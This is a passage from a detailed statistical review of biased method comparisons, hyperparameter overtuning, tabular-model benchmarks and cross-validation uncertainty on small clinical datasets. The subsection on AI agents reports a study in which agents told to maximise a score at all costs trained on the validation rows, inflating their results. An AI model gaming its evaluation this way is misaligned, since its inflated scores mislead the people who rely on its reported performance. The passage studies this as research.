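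Of the 13 methods, eight came first in at least one of the 288 resulting rankings, and another four came second at best. The remaining method, which ignores all patient-specific information, got as high as third. Ten methods came last or tied for last in at least one ranking.

A researcher promoting a method would not run all 288 versions, so Nießl and colleagues simulated one who changes one choice at a time and keeps whatever helps. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and 11 needed no more than two changes. The performance measure and the datasets affected the ranking most, and the treatment of failed runs usually affected it least.

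The rankings were not arbitrary, though. A simple reference model that used only clinical variables came first or second in about half of them, while other methods needed a very particular combination to do well. A win under several measures and on many datasets is better evidence than a win on three datasets. In the hospital study, choosing between accuracy and AUC gives the team a similar opportunity to influence which method wins, even without further hyperparameter tuning.

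### Inventors and neutral judges

Inventors have a reason to make a new method look good. Sauer quotes an unusual admission from the developers of MBCdeg, a method for finding genes whose activity differs between groups. In a preprint, but not in the final version, they wrote that they had claimed high performance because a new method usually needs some merits to be accepted for publication.

Anne-Laure Boulesteix and colleagues proposed neutral comparison studies as a remedy in 2013. As Sauer describes them, these studies are done mainly to compare methods, by reasonably neutral authors who choose the design on rational grounds. People who helped develop any of the competing methods don't count as neutral.

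To see how inventors' results hold up elsewhere, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, swapped the designs of rival papers. They took two papers that each introduced a method for the same task and tested each method on the other paper's datasets, against the other paper's competitors and by its criteria. They did this for two tasks, sorting cancers into subtypes and finding genes with different activity:

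| Method | In its own paper's design | In the rival paper's design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus (subtypes) | clearly the best of four | fourth and sixth of eight on two criteria |
| NEMO (subtypes) | best or close to it | still the best, by a smaller margin |
| SFMEB (genes) | first in 13 of 15 settings | behind every competitor in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg (genes) | good, except where many genes differ | behind every competitor in 10 of 15 settings |

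Three of the four methods lost their advantage. Exchanging the datasets changed the results a lot and exchanging the competitors changed them little, so weak baselines were not the main reason. PINSPlus did poorly in the rival paper, even though the ten cancer types used there were also among the 34 in the PINSPlus paper. With the PINSPlus paper's version of the data, the method found subtypes with significantly different survival for nine of those ten. Nießl and colleagues attribute its poor result with the rival paper's version mainly to different preprocessing.

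The two subtype papers did use different settings for the same competitor, a method called SNF. One allowed up to five clusters and the other up to 15. This changed SNF's results considerably, though not consistently for better or worse. Four methods are too few for a general conclusion, and none of them predicts outcomes from a table, but the experiment is evidence against the idea that untuned competitors explain most inflated claims.

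Differences in expertise can explain some discrepancies without any bias. Inventors know how to get the best from their own method, and an independent team may run it badly. Sauer therefore doesn't treat every difference in tuning as bias, but does fault researchers who put less effort into a rival method than their knowledge of it would allow.

### Boosted trees against neural networks

The longest-running dispute of this kind is over whether boosted trees or neural networks predict better from tabular data. In 2022, Grinsztajn and colleagues concluded that tree-based models still outperformed deep learning on typical tabular data. In 2023, McElfresh and colleagues found that on many datasets the choice between the two families made little difference, or mattered less than lightly tuning the boosted trees.

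Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, built a benchmark that they keep updating, and they compared its protocol with those of earlier studies:

| Study | Configurations per model | Validation splits | Combines configurations | Datasets that meet TabArena's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grinsztajn and colleagues | 400 | 1 | no | 12 of 47 |
| McElfresh and colleagues | 30 | 1 | no | 13 of 196 |
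| TabArena | 200 and the default | 8 | yes | 51 of 51 |

Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51. Their criteria excluded tables with leaks, duplicates of other datasets and data for which a random split would be wrong.

TabArena scores most of its models in three forms, which *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists as default, tuned and tuned with ensembling. For one training set, the procedure works like this:

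1. Run the default configuration and 200 random ones through eight-fold cross-validation, and save their predictions for the left-out rows.
2. For the tuned form, keep the configuration with the best validation score.
3. For the ensembled form, combine several configurations into a weighted average, with weights based on the saved predictions.
4. Score each form on test rows that played no part in steps 1 to 3.

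Tables with fewer than 2,500 rows go through ten rounds of three-fold outer cross-validation, so each model gets 30 test scores per table.

The winner depends on which form of the models is compared. Boosted trees remained strong contenders in 2025, but the best neural networks equalled or beat them when both were tuned and ensembled with a generous time budget. Averaging several configurations generally worked better than keeping only the best one. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, also cites TabArena's finding that a model reaches its full potential only with such an ensemble. A benchmark that reports only the best single configuration can therefore underrate a model, even after 400 tuning attempts.

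Some of the change since 2022 comes from better neural networks rather than from the protocol. TabArena includes designs such as RealMLP and TabM that Grinsztajn and colleagues could not have tested.

Hyperparameter tuning helps linear models less, since penalty strength is often the only setting that matters. Logistic regression probably benefits more from preprocessing, such as log-transforming a variable or adding a nonlinear term for age. A team that tunes the penalty thoroughly can therefore still easily handicap the model by accident if it supplies features in a form that only suits tree-based models.

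### Models that arrive already trained

Pretrained tabular models complicate the idea of equal tuning. TabPFN, the best-known example, is a neural network trained on a vast number of artificial tables. A user supplies labelled rows together with the new rows, and the network outputs predictions without further training. This approach, called in-context learning, leaves the user with little or nothing to tune.

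How much tuning is fair to give the rival models is then a matter of judgement. Giving each model one attempt would leave boosted trees at their defaults, although the pretrained model already contains the results of its developers' long search. Equal computing time is hard to define, since Erickson and colleagues ran the pretrained models on graphics processors and the trees on ordinary ones. The most useful standard is the amount of tuning a competent user could practically do on the table in question. TabArena's search takes 201 × 8 = 1,608 fits per training set, which a boosted-tree program can usually finish in minutes on a few hundred rows, so there is little reason to leave XGBoost untuned when comparing it with TabPFN on a small table.

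Pretrained models have kept their lead against rivals with that budget. Erickson and colleagues found in 2025 that they dominated on small data even without tuning. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces TabArena's ratings for its 36 smaller datasets as of June 10, 2026. They use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected win in 91% of pairings:

| Model | Type | Elo | Expected wins against LightGBM |
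|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.6, default | pretrained | 1602 | 77% |
| TabICLv2, default | pretrained | 1575 | 74% |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | neural network | 1483 | 63% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | boosted trees | 1389 | – |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | boosted trees | 1362 | 46% |
| XGBoost, tuned and ensembled | boosted trees | 1324 | 41% |

The newer TabPFN-3 had a rating of 1642, which implies an expected win rate of 81% against LightGBM. Unequal tuning can't explain these leads, because the tree models had the larger hyperparameter search. The order among the pretrained models is much less certain, since their 95% intervals overlap widely.

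Elo ratings also count wins but ignore their size. A model could beat LightGBM on four tables out of five by a tenth of a point each time, which would make no practical difference in a hospital. A combined rating can hide differences between kinds of task too, so *Position* analyses TabArena's 30 two-class, eight multi-class and 13 regression datasets separately.

Even the small datasets in TabArena have at least 500 training rows, more than the hospital has. TabBench V2, a benchmark by the company Neuralk AI, includes tables with as few as 100 rows. According to Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, the newest pretrained models won about 83% of the benchmark's comparisons on accuracy. That figure covers 189 classification tasks with up to 150,000 rows, so it may not hold for the smallest ones.

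*Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, 2026) compared 13 models on 19 datasets, the smallest with 435 rows. In the October ratings, a pretrained model called LimiX-2 led with 1503. LightGBM had 673 and XGBoost had 527, slightly below logistic regression at 554. All models had the same cross-validation splits, but that doesn't guarantee equal tuning. The low ratings of LightGBM and XGBoost would count against boosted trees in general only if their hyperparameters had also been properly tuned.

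TabArena isn't a neutral comparison in Boulesteix's sense. Mindful Modeler points out in *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* (2026) that researchers from the lab behind TabPFN take part in it, though he doesn't suspect wrongdoing. A TabArena founder also developed RealMLP. But Erickson and colleagues settled many of the search spaces with the models' developers, which reduces the risk that a competing model loses because the benchmark team didn't know how to run it. TabArena's code and results are also public.

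A public leaderboard can also become validation data, because developers who release a new version every few months see which ideas raise their rating. Sauer describes the same problem when inventors refine a method on the datasets they later use to present it. Nothing here shows that this has inflated the ratings of pretrained models, and heavily reused test sets have remained reliable elsewhere. But a team gets better evidence about its own problem from its own data that it has not used for training or tuning.

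### When defaults are the right comparison

Many people never tune anything. If a clinic will run a package at its default settings, it needs to know how well the package performs at those settings, and a tuned baseline would show performance at settings that nobody there will use. Good defaults are also an achievement, since they save every later user a hyperparameter search. On this view, a pretrained model that works well without tuning deserves credit for it.

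The reply is sound as long as the claim matches the comparison. Sauer notes that the result of any benchmark carries an unspoken condition about the expertise of the person who runs the methods. Stating that condition resolves most of the dispute:

| Comparison | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Both models at defaults | Without tuning, A does better than B in these versions of the software |
| Both tuned with comparable effort | A does better than B for users who tune |
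| A tuned, B at defaults | This tuned version of A does better than an untuned B |
| A tuned, B the model already in use | Replacing the current model would improve predictions |

In the invented example, gradient boosting leads by four points only when it is tuned and logistic regression is left at its defaults. The lead is one point when both models are tuned or neither is, so it would be wrong to report that gradient boosting outperforms logistic regression by four points. A hospital that already runs the default logistic regression could still reasonably switch to tuned gradient boosting for the four-point gain, although tuning its current model would gain three of those points.

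## How much tuning helps and how much it inflates on small tables

When a hospital tunes a model on 200 rows, the search may end with a worse setting than one it found earlier, so the hospital may not gain the three points it expects. Cawley and Talbot saw this overtuning in their simulations. Whether tuning helps on a small table depends on how often overtuning happens and how much it lowers accuracy.

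### A search of four settings

Suppose the hospital team tries four settings of gradient boosting in turn, and that someone with unlimited patients could look up the true error of each:

| Setting | Validation error | True error | Leader after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | 26% | 27% | setting 1 |
| 2 | 23% | 24% | setting 2 |
| 3 | 24% | 22% | setting 2 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | setting 4 |

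The team keeps setting 4, which has the lowest validation error. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give formulas for what went wrong. Let $\lambda_t^*$ be the leader after $t$ settings, with validation error $\text{val}(\lambda_t^*)$ and true error $\text{test}(\lambda_t^*)$. Overtuning compares the current leader with the best leader so far:

$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{s \le t}\, \text{test}(\lambda_s^*).$$

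Here it is 25 − 24 = 1 point. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest true improvement that any leader made on the first setting:

$$\tilde{\text{ot}}_t = \frac{\text{ot}_t}{\text{test}(\lambda_1^*) - \min_{s \le t}\, \text{test}(\lambda_s^*)}.$$

The team had gained three points with setting 2 and lost one of them with setting 4, so its relative overtuning is 1/3. If the true error of setting 4 had been 28%, the value would have been 4/3. A value above 1 means the tuned model is worse than the one the search started with, which Schneider and colleagues call severe overtuning.

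Meta-overfitting is the gap between the true error and the validation error of the current leader:

$$\text{of}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \text{val}(\lambda_t^*).$$

In the example, this difference is 25 − 20 = 5 points, which is how much a paper would exaggerate the model's accuracy. Setting 3 was the best of the four but never led. Test regret also counts missed settings like this one, because it compares the final choice with every setting tried. Here it is 25 − 22 = 3 points.

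Overtuning requires some meta-overfitting, since a search guided by the true errors would never replace its current best setting with a worse one. Meta-overfitting can occur without overtuning, because a bias shared by all the settings leaves their order unchanged. A procedure can also avoid overtuning and still be bad, because a team that tries only one setting can't overtune, even if that setting is poor.

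### Seven collections of tuning runs

Schneider and colleagues calculated relative overtuning for seven public collections of tuning runs that recorded both validation and test performance. The runs tried settings either from a fixed grid or drawn at random. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible gain. In about 10%, overtuning was severe enough that the tuned model did worse on test data than one with the first or default setting.

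These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning gained less than 0.001 on the test data (0.1 percentage points of accuracy), because dividing by so small a gain gives unstable values. Only about 37% of all runs gained at least 0.001 and kept the whole gain. Tuning also did harm in some of the excluded runs. When no later leader beats the default, the formula's denominator is zero and the run is excluded, however bad the final choice was. The 10% may therefore understate how often tuning made a model worse.

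The FCNet collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs overtuned and more than 15% did so severely. The ranking of the learners also varied between collections. Boosted trees were among the most robust methods in two, but CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, was among the most prone to overtuning in two others.

The choice of score had a more consistent effect. Searches that optimised accuracy generally overtuned more than searches that optimised log loss, which penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the true outcome. Unlike accuracy, log loss changes with every change in that probability.

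### Optimism and loss at 500 rows

One of the seven collections comes from an experiment by Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), who varied the conditions systematically. They tuned four learners: elastic net (a penalised logistic regression), a small neural network, XGBoost and CatBoost. They used three performance measures, tables of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 rows, and four resampling schemes:

- a single holdout, with 80% of the rows for training and 20% for validation;
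- five random holdouts of that kind;
- five-fold cross-validation;
- five-fold cross-validation repeated five times on different folds.

With ten two-class datasets and ten repetitions, this makes 14,400 runs. Each run tried 500 random settings, and the test scores came from a separate set of 5,000 rows.

Schneider and colleagues fitted regressions to these runs, in which each condition adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Adding up their coefficients for accuracy and 500 rows gives these approximate sizes, in percentage points:

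| Learner | Optimism: one holdout | Optimism: 5-fold | Optimism: 5 × 5-fold | Regret: one holdout | Regret: 5-fold | Regret: 5 × 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| XGBoost | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Neural network | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| CatBoost | 5.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

*(Optimism is meta-overfitting. Regret is the accuracy lost by not choosing the best of the 500 settings.)*

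A team that tunes CatBoost on a single holdout would overstate its accuracy by about five points, and repeated cross-validation would cut this to about two. The holdout is unreliable because it leaves only 100 rows for validation, whereas five-fold cross-validation scores all 500. Five random holdouts need as many fits as five-fold cross-validation and do almost as well.

The regret is usually much smaller than the optimism, which supports the defenders of flat cross-validation. Repeating the folds raises the number of fits from 2,500 to 12,500 and removes another 0.8 points of optimism from the score, but only about 0.15 points of regret from the choice.

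These figures are rough, because an additive model assumes that cross-validation helps by the same amount at every sample size. For elastic net with 5,000 rows and repeated cross-validation, the coefficients add up to an optimism of −2.4 points, which is implausible. Resampling probably matters more on small tables than an additive model can capture. If so, the figures for 500 rows understate the optimism of a single holdout and overstate that of cross-validation.

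The final models also had a small advantage because they were trained on all 500 rows, while the models behind the validation scores were trained on 400. The measured gap is therefore probably a little smaller than the optimism from selection alone.

Two further regressions model how often a search overtunes and by how much. The chance of some overtuning by the end of a search was about 34% for elastic net and 72% for CatBoost, with 500 rows, a single holdout and accuracy as the score. Repeated cross-validation lowered the chance for CatBoost only to 62%. The odds of overtuning rose over roughly the first 380 settings tried and then levelled off.

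When a search did overtune, the typical relative overtuning was about 0.17 for elastic net and 2.5 for CatBoost. Most of the CatBoost searches that overtuned in these conditions therefore seem to have ended with worse performance than they started with. With repeated cross-validation, CatBoost's fitted value is still 1.5, and it drops below 1, to about 0.7, only if log loss also replaces accuracy. CatBoost's values can be high even when the losses are small. If most of its settings perform about equally well, the search can gain little, and a small mistake can cancel the whole gain.

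### New splits for every setting

A hyperparameter search normally scores all its settings on the same split. Nagler and colleagues instead drew a new random split for each setting, known as reshuffling, and found that this often led to better final models, especially with a single holdout.

Schneider and colleagues found that, in runs using a single holdout and AUC, reshuffling reduced the odds of overtuning by 23% and its typical relative size by 24%. It also produced better models, lowering test regret by 0.6 points, but it made their scores much more misleading, raising meta-overfitting by 5.5 points.

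On a fixed split, the same 100 validation rows favour the same kinds of setting throughout the search. Reshuffling draws a new split for each setting, which stops that advantage from persisting. But it also makes the random errors in the scores more independent, which raises the highest score. Across all performance measures and resampling schemes, reshuffling slightly increased overtuning. It is mainly useful when a team can run only one fit per setting, which is rarely the case with a few hundred rows.

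### Searches that learn from earlier scores

Unlike random search, Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to decide which setting to try next. This adds a second source of overfitting to the validation data. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) distinguish selection-based meta-overfitting, which comes from picking the best score at the end, from adaptive meta-overfitting, which arises as the search moves towards settings that happen to suit the validation rows.

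Schneider and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with random search on 64 datasets. Bayesian optimisation had more meta-overfitting but slightly better test scores. Larger validation sets reduced the part of meta-overfitting that came from selection, but the part that came from adaptive search could persist. Ten-fold cross-validation led to less meta-overfitting than a holdout.

The evidence on longer searches is mixed. Schröder and colleagues found that adaptive meta-overfitting grew with the number of settings tried. Fabris and Freitas (2019) had found no such relationship for the program Auto-sklearn on 17 datasets, although they often saw gaps on tables of 1,000 rows or fewer.

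In Schneider and colleagues' comparison, two Bayesian optimisers overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when they did, the overtuning was about a quarter smaller. HEBO also had lower test regret than random search, by 0.2 points of AUC, while SMAC3's difference in test regret could have been due to chance. This evidence gives no reason to avoid Bayesian optimisation on a small table, as long as researchers don't report its best validation score as the model's performance.

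Two other remedies have had disappointing results. Stopping HEBO early reduced the size of overtuning by about 24% under five-fold cross-validation, but overtuning was already mild there, and stopping early can miss better settings. Keeping an extra set of rows just for choosing the final setting can produce worse models, as Lévesque (2018) found with support vector machines on 118 datasets, because it leaves fewer rows for the search.

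### Risk predictions from a few hundred patients

Nagler and colleagues' smallest tables had 500 rows. Dunias, Van Calster and colleagues (2024) included smaller ones in *A comparison of hyperparameter tuning procedures for clinical prediction models*, which simulated tables with eight predictors and 193 to 1,834 patients. They tuned random forests and three penalised logistic regressions (ridge, lasso and elastic net), then tested each model on 100,000 new patients.

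They also measured the calibration slope, which shows whether the predicted risks are spread out correctly. The target is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close to the average. The results for 408 patients, 30% of whom had the event, show how differently the two measures respond to the tuning procedure:

| Tuning procedure | AUC, ridge | Slope, ridge | AUC, random forest | Slope, random forest |
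|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 0.742 | 1.11 | 0.725 | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | 0.742 | 1.10 | 0.725 | 1.15 |
| 5-fold, repeated 20 times | 0.742 | 1.12 | 0.727 | 1.18 |
| Bootstrap, 500 samples | 0.742 | 1.20 | 0.728 | 1.25 |
| 5-fold, one-standard-error rule | 0.742 | 2.05 | 0.722 | 1.29 |

*(Average AUC and median slope over 500 simulated datasets.)*

The choice of tuning method hardly affects the AUC of these models, but the calibration slopes show a serious problem with the one-standard-error rule. To avoid fitting noise, this rule picks the simplest model whose score lies within one standard error of the best. For ridge regression, it shrank the predictions so much that the differences between patients' predicted log-odds were only about half as large as they should have been. A hospital that used those predictions would underestimate the risk of its sickest patients.

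Dunias and colleagues found no clear benefit from repeating cross-validation. That fits the small effect of repetition on regret in the larger experiment, but they didn't study the optimism of the winning score. They compared tuning procedures only with one another, not with default settings, so their simulations can't show whether tuning was worthwhile.

A single small sample can still give an unlucky result. In one example, models were tuned on 338 patients drawn from a database of 5,914 women with ovarian masses and tested on the rest. The random forest tuned by ten-fold cross-validation had an AUC of 0.766 and a calibration slope of 0.70, so its predictions were far too extreme. With bootstrap tuning, its AUC was 0.784 and its slope was 1.40. Ridge regression had an AUC of 0.779 under every tuning procedure, but its slope was 1.26 with five-fold cross-validation and 1.45 with ten-fold.

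### A search with almost no gap

The optimism can nearly disappear when there is little to tune and the signal is strong. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on a language model's internal activity to detect whether an answer is correct. Their main dataset has 817 questions with both correct and incorrect answers. The classifier was a logistic regression with a fixed penalty, so only the network layer and the number of dimensions had to be chosen.

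Using nested cross-validation, Cho and colleagues found a bias in AUC of 0.005 for the language model Qwen2-7B, where the classifier reached 0.94, and 0.026 for GPT-2 Large, where it reached 0.84. They call both biases negligible. The first is, but a bias of 0.026 would be enough to reorder many published comparisons.

### When AI agents do the searching

AI agents now write, run and revise whole pipelines on their own, which gives them far more freedom than choosing from a grid of settings. Most measurements of the resulting gap between the solution an agent selects and the best one it produces, as judged by hidden test data, come from MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle competitions. This gap resembles test regret, but it cannot be converted into points of accuracy because both solutions are scored as percentiles of the human leaderboard.

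*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents one fixed validation split with hidden labels in each of 30 competitions. After 24 hours, the selected solutions were about four percentile points below the best available. When the agents instead made their own splits and reported their own scores, the final result was 15 points lower after 24 hours and almost 20 points lower after 72, according to the results table (the text gives 13.0 and 18.4). Those agents made no progress between 24 and 72 hours, while the agents with the fixed split kept improving.

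Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the damage to inconsistent evaluation rather than to memorised validation data. With the fixed split, choosing the final solution by the scores the search had maximised worked nearly as well as choosing it by scores on unseen rows. Without the fixed split, a lucky split or a scoring bug could misdirect the search. One such bug produced perfect validation scores.

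Later experiments support this. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, ran agents for 24 hours on 29 competitions. The gap was 1.9 percentile points when one agent worked in a single long session, and 6.8 when the system picked the best of many independent attempts. They suspect the independent attempts each used a different validation method, so their scores weren't comparable. Reshuffling is different because it changes the splits but keeps the validation set size and scoring method the same.

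In 12-hour runs, giving all attempts a common starting pipeline and validation method cut the gap from 5.4 to 2.0 points, but the selected solutions were no better than before. The best available solution fell from the 68th percentile to the 63rd. Brilliantov and colleagues caution that their data are too noisy for firm conclusions about these remedies.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) measured the gap between validation and holdout accuracy for agents based on Claude. The agents worked on five classification tasks and learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. The gap was 0.0 to 1.9 points. Agents that saw the numerical scores didn't visibly overfit either, even over hundreds of attempts. Agents did overfit when they could open the validation data and had instructions to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints,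 their validation result was more than 10% better than their holdout result, often because they had trained on the validation rows.

The reassuring results come from large validation sets, since Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation rows in every task. For 5,000 rows and up to 50 attempts, their basic formula guarantees that the first model's validation accuracy is within 2.4 points of the truth and the seventh improvement's is within 4.7 points. With 200 rows, these limits widen to 12 and 23 points. Actual gaps would usually be much smaller, but a hospital that runs an agent on data from 200 patients can't infer from these experiments that its validation score will be nearly right.

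### When tuning is worth it on a few hundred rows

Tuning is most clearly worthwhile for a learner whose performance depends strongly on one or two settings, such as the penalty in a regression. Searching over the penalty takes little computation, and elastic net had the smallest optimism and regret in the factorial experiment. Gradient boosting can benefit too. Wright and colleagues' nested estimate of a 4.4-point gain on their heart data already accounts for poorly chosen settings, although it comes from a single dataset.

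The case for tuning is weaker for a program such as CatBoost, where the gains from searching often disappeared entirely. A team with a few hundred rows could reasonably use the default settings, or try a few dozen settings including the default. Comparing the default's cross-validation score with the best score found then gives the apparent gain from tuning. At 500 rows, five-fold cross-validation overestimates the performance of a tuned CatBoost model by about three points, so an apparent gain of two points is not good evidence of a real improvement.

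Five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation should be the minimum for choosing settings on small tables, where a single holdout is a poor choice. Repeating the cross-validation five times is worthwhile if the model trains quickly. With five folds, testing fifty settings this way takes 1,250 fits. If the model's probabilities matter, log loss is a better guide than accuracy, and the team should avoid the one-standard-error rule.

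This advice is least certain for the smallest tables. In Schneider and colleagues' regressions, going from 1,000 rows to 500 added 1.3 points of optimism and 0.5 points of regret. Both are probably larger at 200 rows, but the factorial experiment has no data at that size.

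## Whether a small dataset can separate the models at all

A sceptic could accept all the criticisms so far and still argue that they hardly matter in a study of 200 patients. Removing the bias from a score usually lowers it by a few points, while chance alone can move it by six points in either direction. On this view, the hospital team's unbiased estimate from nested cross-validation is nearly useless, and no procedure could show which of the eight classifiers is best.

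Whether random error obscures the bias depends on the size of the bias. With 200 patients and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 3.1 points, about the same as the expected optimism from choosing among 50 fairly similar settings. A bias of one standard error moderately lowers the chance that a 95% confidence interval contains the truth, to about 83%. A leak that adds 30 points amounts to about ten standard errors, which is too large for random error to obscure. Bias also matters more across a literature, because random errors average out over many studies while selection pushes scores up in all of them.

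### What 40 test patients can show

Suppose the team trains one model on 160 patients and it classifies 30 of the other 40 correctly, an accuracy of 75%. The standard error is again 6.8 points, so the usual 95% confidence interval extends 13 points (1.96 standard errors) either way. The true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from 62% to 88%.

A method for computing 95% intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and the share that actually contain it is the method's coverage. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) ranks coverage above width, since narrow intervals that often miss the true value make readers overconfident.

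The usual formula for the standard error is unreliable for very high scores. If the model classified all 40 patients correctly, the formula would give a standard error of zero. Bootstrapping the 40 predictions would also give zero, because every resample would contain only correct predictions. The Wilson interval, the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with the result, would be 91% to 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares several such formulas and suggests correcting the bootstrap with pseudo-counts, which work like a few imaginary extra predictions. The choice of formula makes little difference for 30 correct out of 40, where the Wilson interval is 60% to 86%.

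### Two models on the same patients

Comparing two models on the same test patients is easier than measuring the performance of either one, because an easy set of patients raises both scores. Patients whom both models classify correctly, or both misclassify, don't help show which model is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the patients whom exactly one model classifies correctly.

Suppose the two models disagree on six of the 40 test patients, and the first is right on five of them. Its accuracy is then 10 points higher. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would be

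$$p = 2 \times \frac{1 + 6}{2^6} = 0.22.$$

The 1 and the 6 are the numbers of ways one model can win none or one of the six tosses, and the factor of 2 is needed because this could happen to either model. A lead of 10 points is therefore weak evidence. With five disagreements, p is 0.06 even if one model wins all five. The smallest lead that gives a p below the conventional 0.05 is six wins and no losses, or 15 points.

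The same test shows how much the invented study's results table could establish, if its 200 left-out predictions counted as one test set:

| Gradient boosting against | Lead, in patients | Smallest possible p | Largest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4 | 0.13 | above 0.6 |
| Logistic regression | 12 | below 0.001 | about 0.2 |
| Decision tree | 21 | below 0.001 | about 0.03 |

The p-value is smallest when gradient boosting is right every time the two models disagree, and largest when the models never misclassify the same patient. Whatever the pattern of mistakes, the lead over the single tree is significant and the lead over the random forest is not. The team put the comparison with logistic regression in its abstract but didn't publish how many patients those two models disagreed on, and that number determines whether the lead is significant. With 30 disagreements p would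 be 0.04, and with 40 it would be 0.08.

These p-values are too favourable to gradient boosting, because its score includes the gain from picking the best of 50 settings. McNemar's test also treats the two fitted models as fixed, so it can't show which algorithm would perform better after training on a different 160 patients. Cross-validation doesn't fit that assumption either, since its predictions come from five different models.

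### Why fold scores are not independent

Many researchers instead calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the fold scores by the square root of the number of folds. This formula is meant for independent scores, and the fold scores aren't independent because the folds share data. In five-fold cross-validation on 200 patients, any two of the five models share 120 of their 160 training patients, and each patient used to test one model is also used to train the other four.

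Bates and colleagues describe the consequences with three numbers. Let $a_1$ be the variance of the error on one patient, $a_2$ the covariance between the errors on two patients in the same fold, and $a_3$ the covariance for two patients in different folds. With $n$ patients in $K$ folds of $m$ patients each, the variance of the cross-validation score is

$$\frac{a_1 + (m-1)\,a_2 + (n-m)\,a_3}{n}.$$

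The simplest interval, based on the errors of individual patients, keeps only the $a_1/n$ term of the variance and leaves out the covariances between patients' errors. These covariances are usually positive, and even tiny ones add up because there are so many pairs of patients. With 200 patients, an average correlation of just 0.005 between two patients' errors doubles the variance. In a simulation with 90 rows and 1,000 features, Bates and colleagues found that the simple variance estimate was too small by a factor of 2.65. Intervals that should have missed the true value 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

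Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no unbiased estimator of the variance of a k-fold cross-validation estimate can be computed from a single run. Roughly, this is because some chance variation raises or lowers all the errors together, so it can't be measured from the differences between them, and one run supplies only one draw of it.

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, warned brain-imaging researchers that error bars are about ±10% with 100 samples and that the standard error across folds strongly underestimates them. The binomial formula gives ±8 to ±10 points for 100 independent predictions at accuracies between 50% and 75%, so most of that uncertainty comes from having only 100 people. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted the simulations to AUC and also found that the error bars were often too narrow, even with well-behaved artificial data and equal folds.

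### The corrected t-test

Nadeau and Bengio proposed a simple correction in 2003. Suppose a researcher scores two models on $J$ different splits, each with $n_{\text{train}}$ training rows and $n_{\text{test}}$ test rows. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the $J$ differences in score. The naive squared standard error of the average difference is $s^2/J$. The corrected one is

$$\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right) s^2.$$

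Ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation give $J = 100$, and each test set has one ninth as many rows as its training set. The naive standard error is $0.1s$, and the corrected one is $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.111}\,s = 0.348s$, about 3.5 times as large.

The correction can reverse a conclusion. Suppose gradient boosting leads by an average of 2 points over the 100 folds, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The naive standard error is 0.6 points, which gives t = 3.3 and p = 0.001. The corrected standard error is 2.1 points, which gives t = 0.96 and p = 0.34. The corrected standard error is believable because a single set of 200 test patients would give a standard error of 1.9 points if the two models' predictions differed for 7.5% of them.

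Repeating the cross-validation enough times makes the naive standard error arbitrarily small, so any gap can become "significant" without any new patients. With ten folds, the corrected standard error never falls below $s/3$, but it isn't exact. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes the correction factor as heuristic and states it for repeated random splits, so applying it to repeated cross-validation is a further approximation.

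### Estimating the uncertainty from the data

An interval for a single model's error needs a defined target, which could be the error of this fitted model or the average error of models trained on similar datasets. Bates and colleagues show that, in linear regression, if another researcher had the same patients' measurements but a fresh set of outcomes, their cross-validation score would be as informative about the error of your fitted model as your own score.

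They nevertheless built their intervals for the fitted model, because they found a way to estimate how far cross-validation misses its error. Their version of nested cross-validation works like this:

1. Leave one fold out and run ordinary cross-validation on the other folds, which gives an estimated error.
2. Train one model on all those other folds and measure its error on the left-out fold.
3. Square the difference between the two figures.
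4. Subtract the part of this square that comes from the left-out fold's small size, which is the variance of its errors divided by its number of rows.
5. Repeat for every fold and many random divisions of the data, and average the results.

The average estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation. Its square root, after a small adjustment for sample size, replaces the naive standard error. Bates and colleagues also keep the result between the naive standard error and $\sqrt{K}$ times that value.

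They compared the scheme with naive intervals and with a single split that used 80% of the rows for training. All three methods aimed to miss the fitted model's error 10% of the time:

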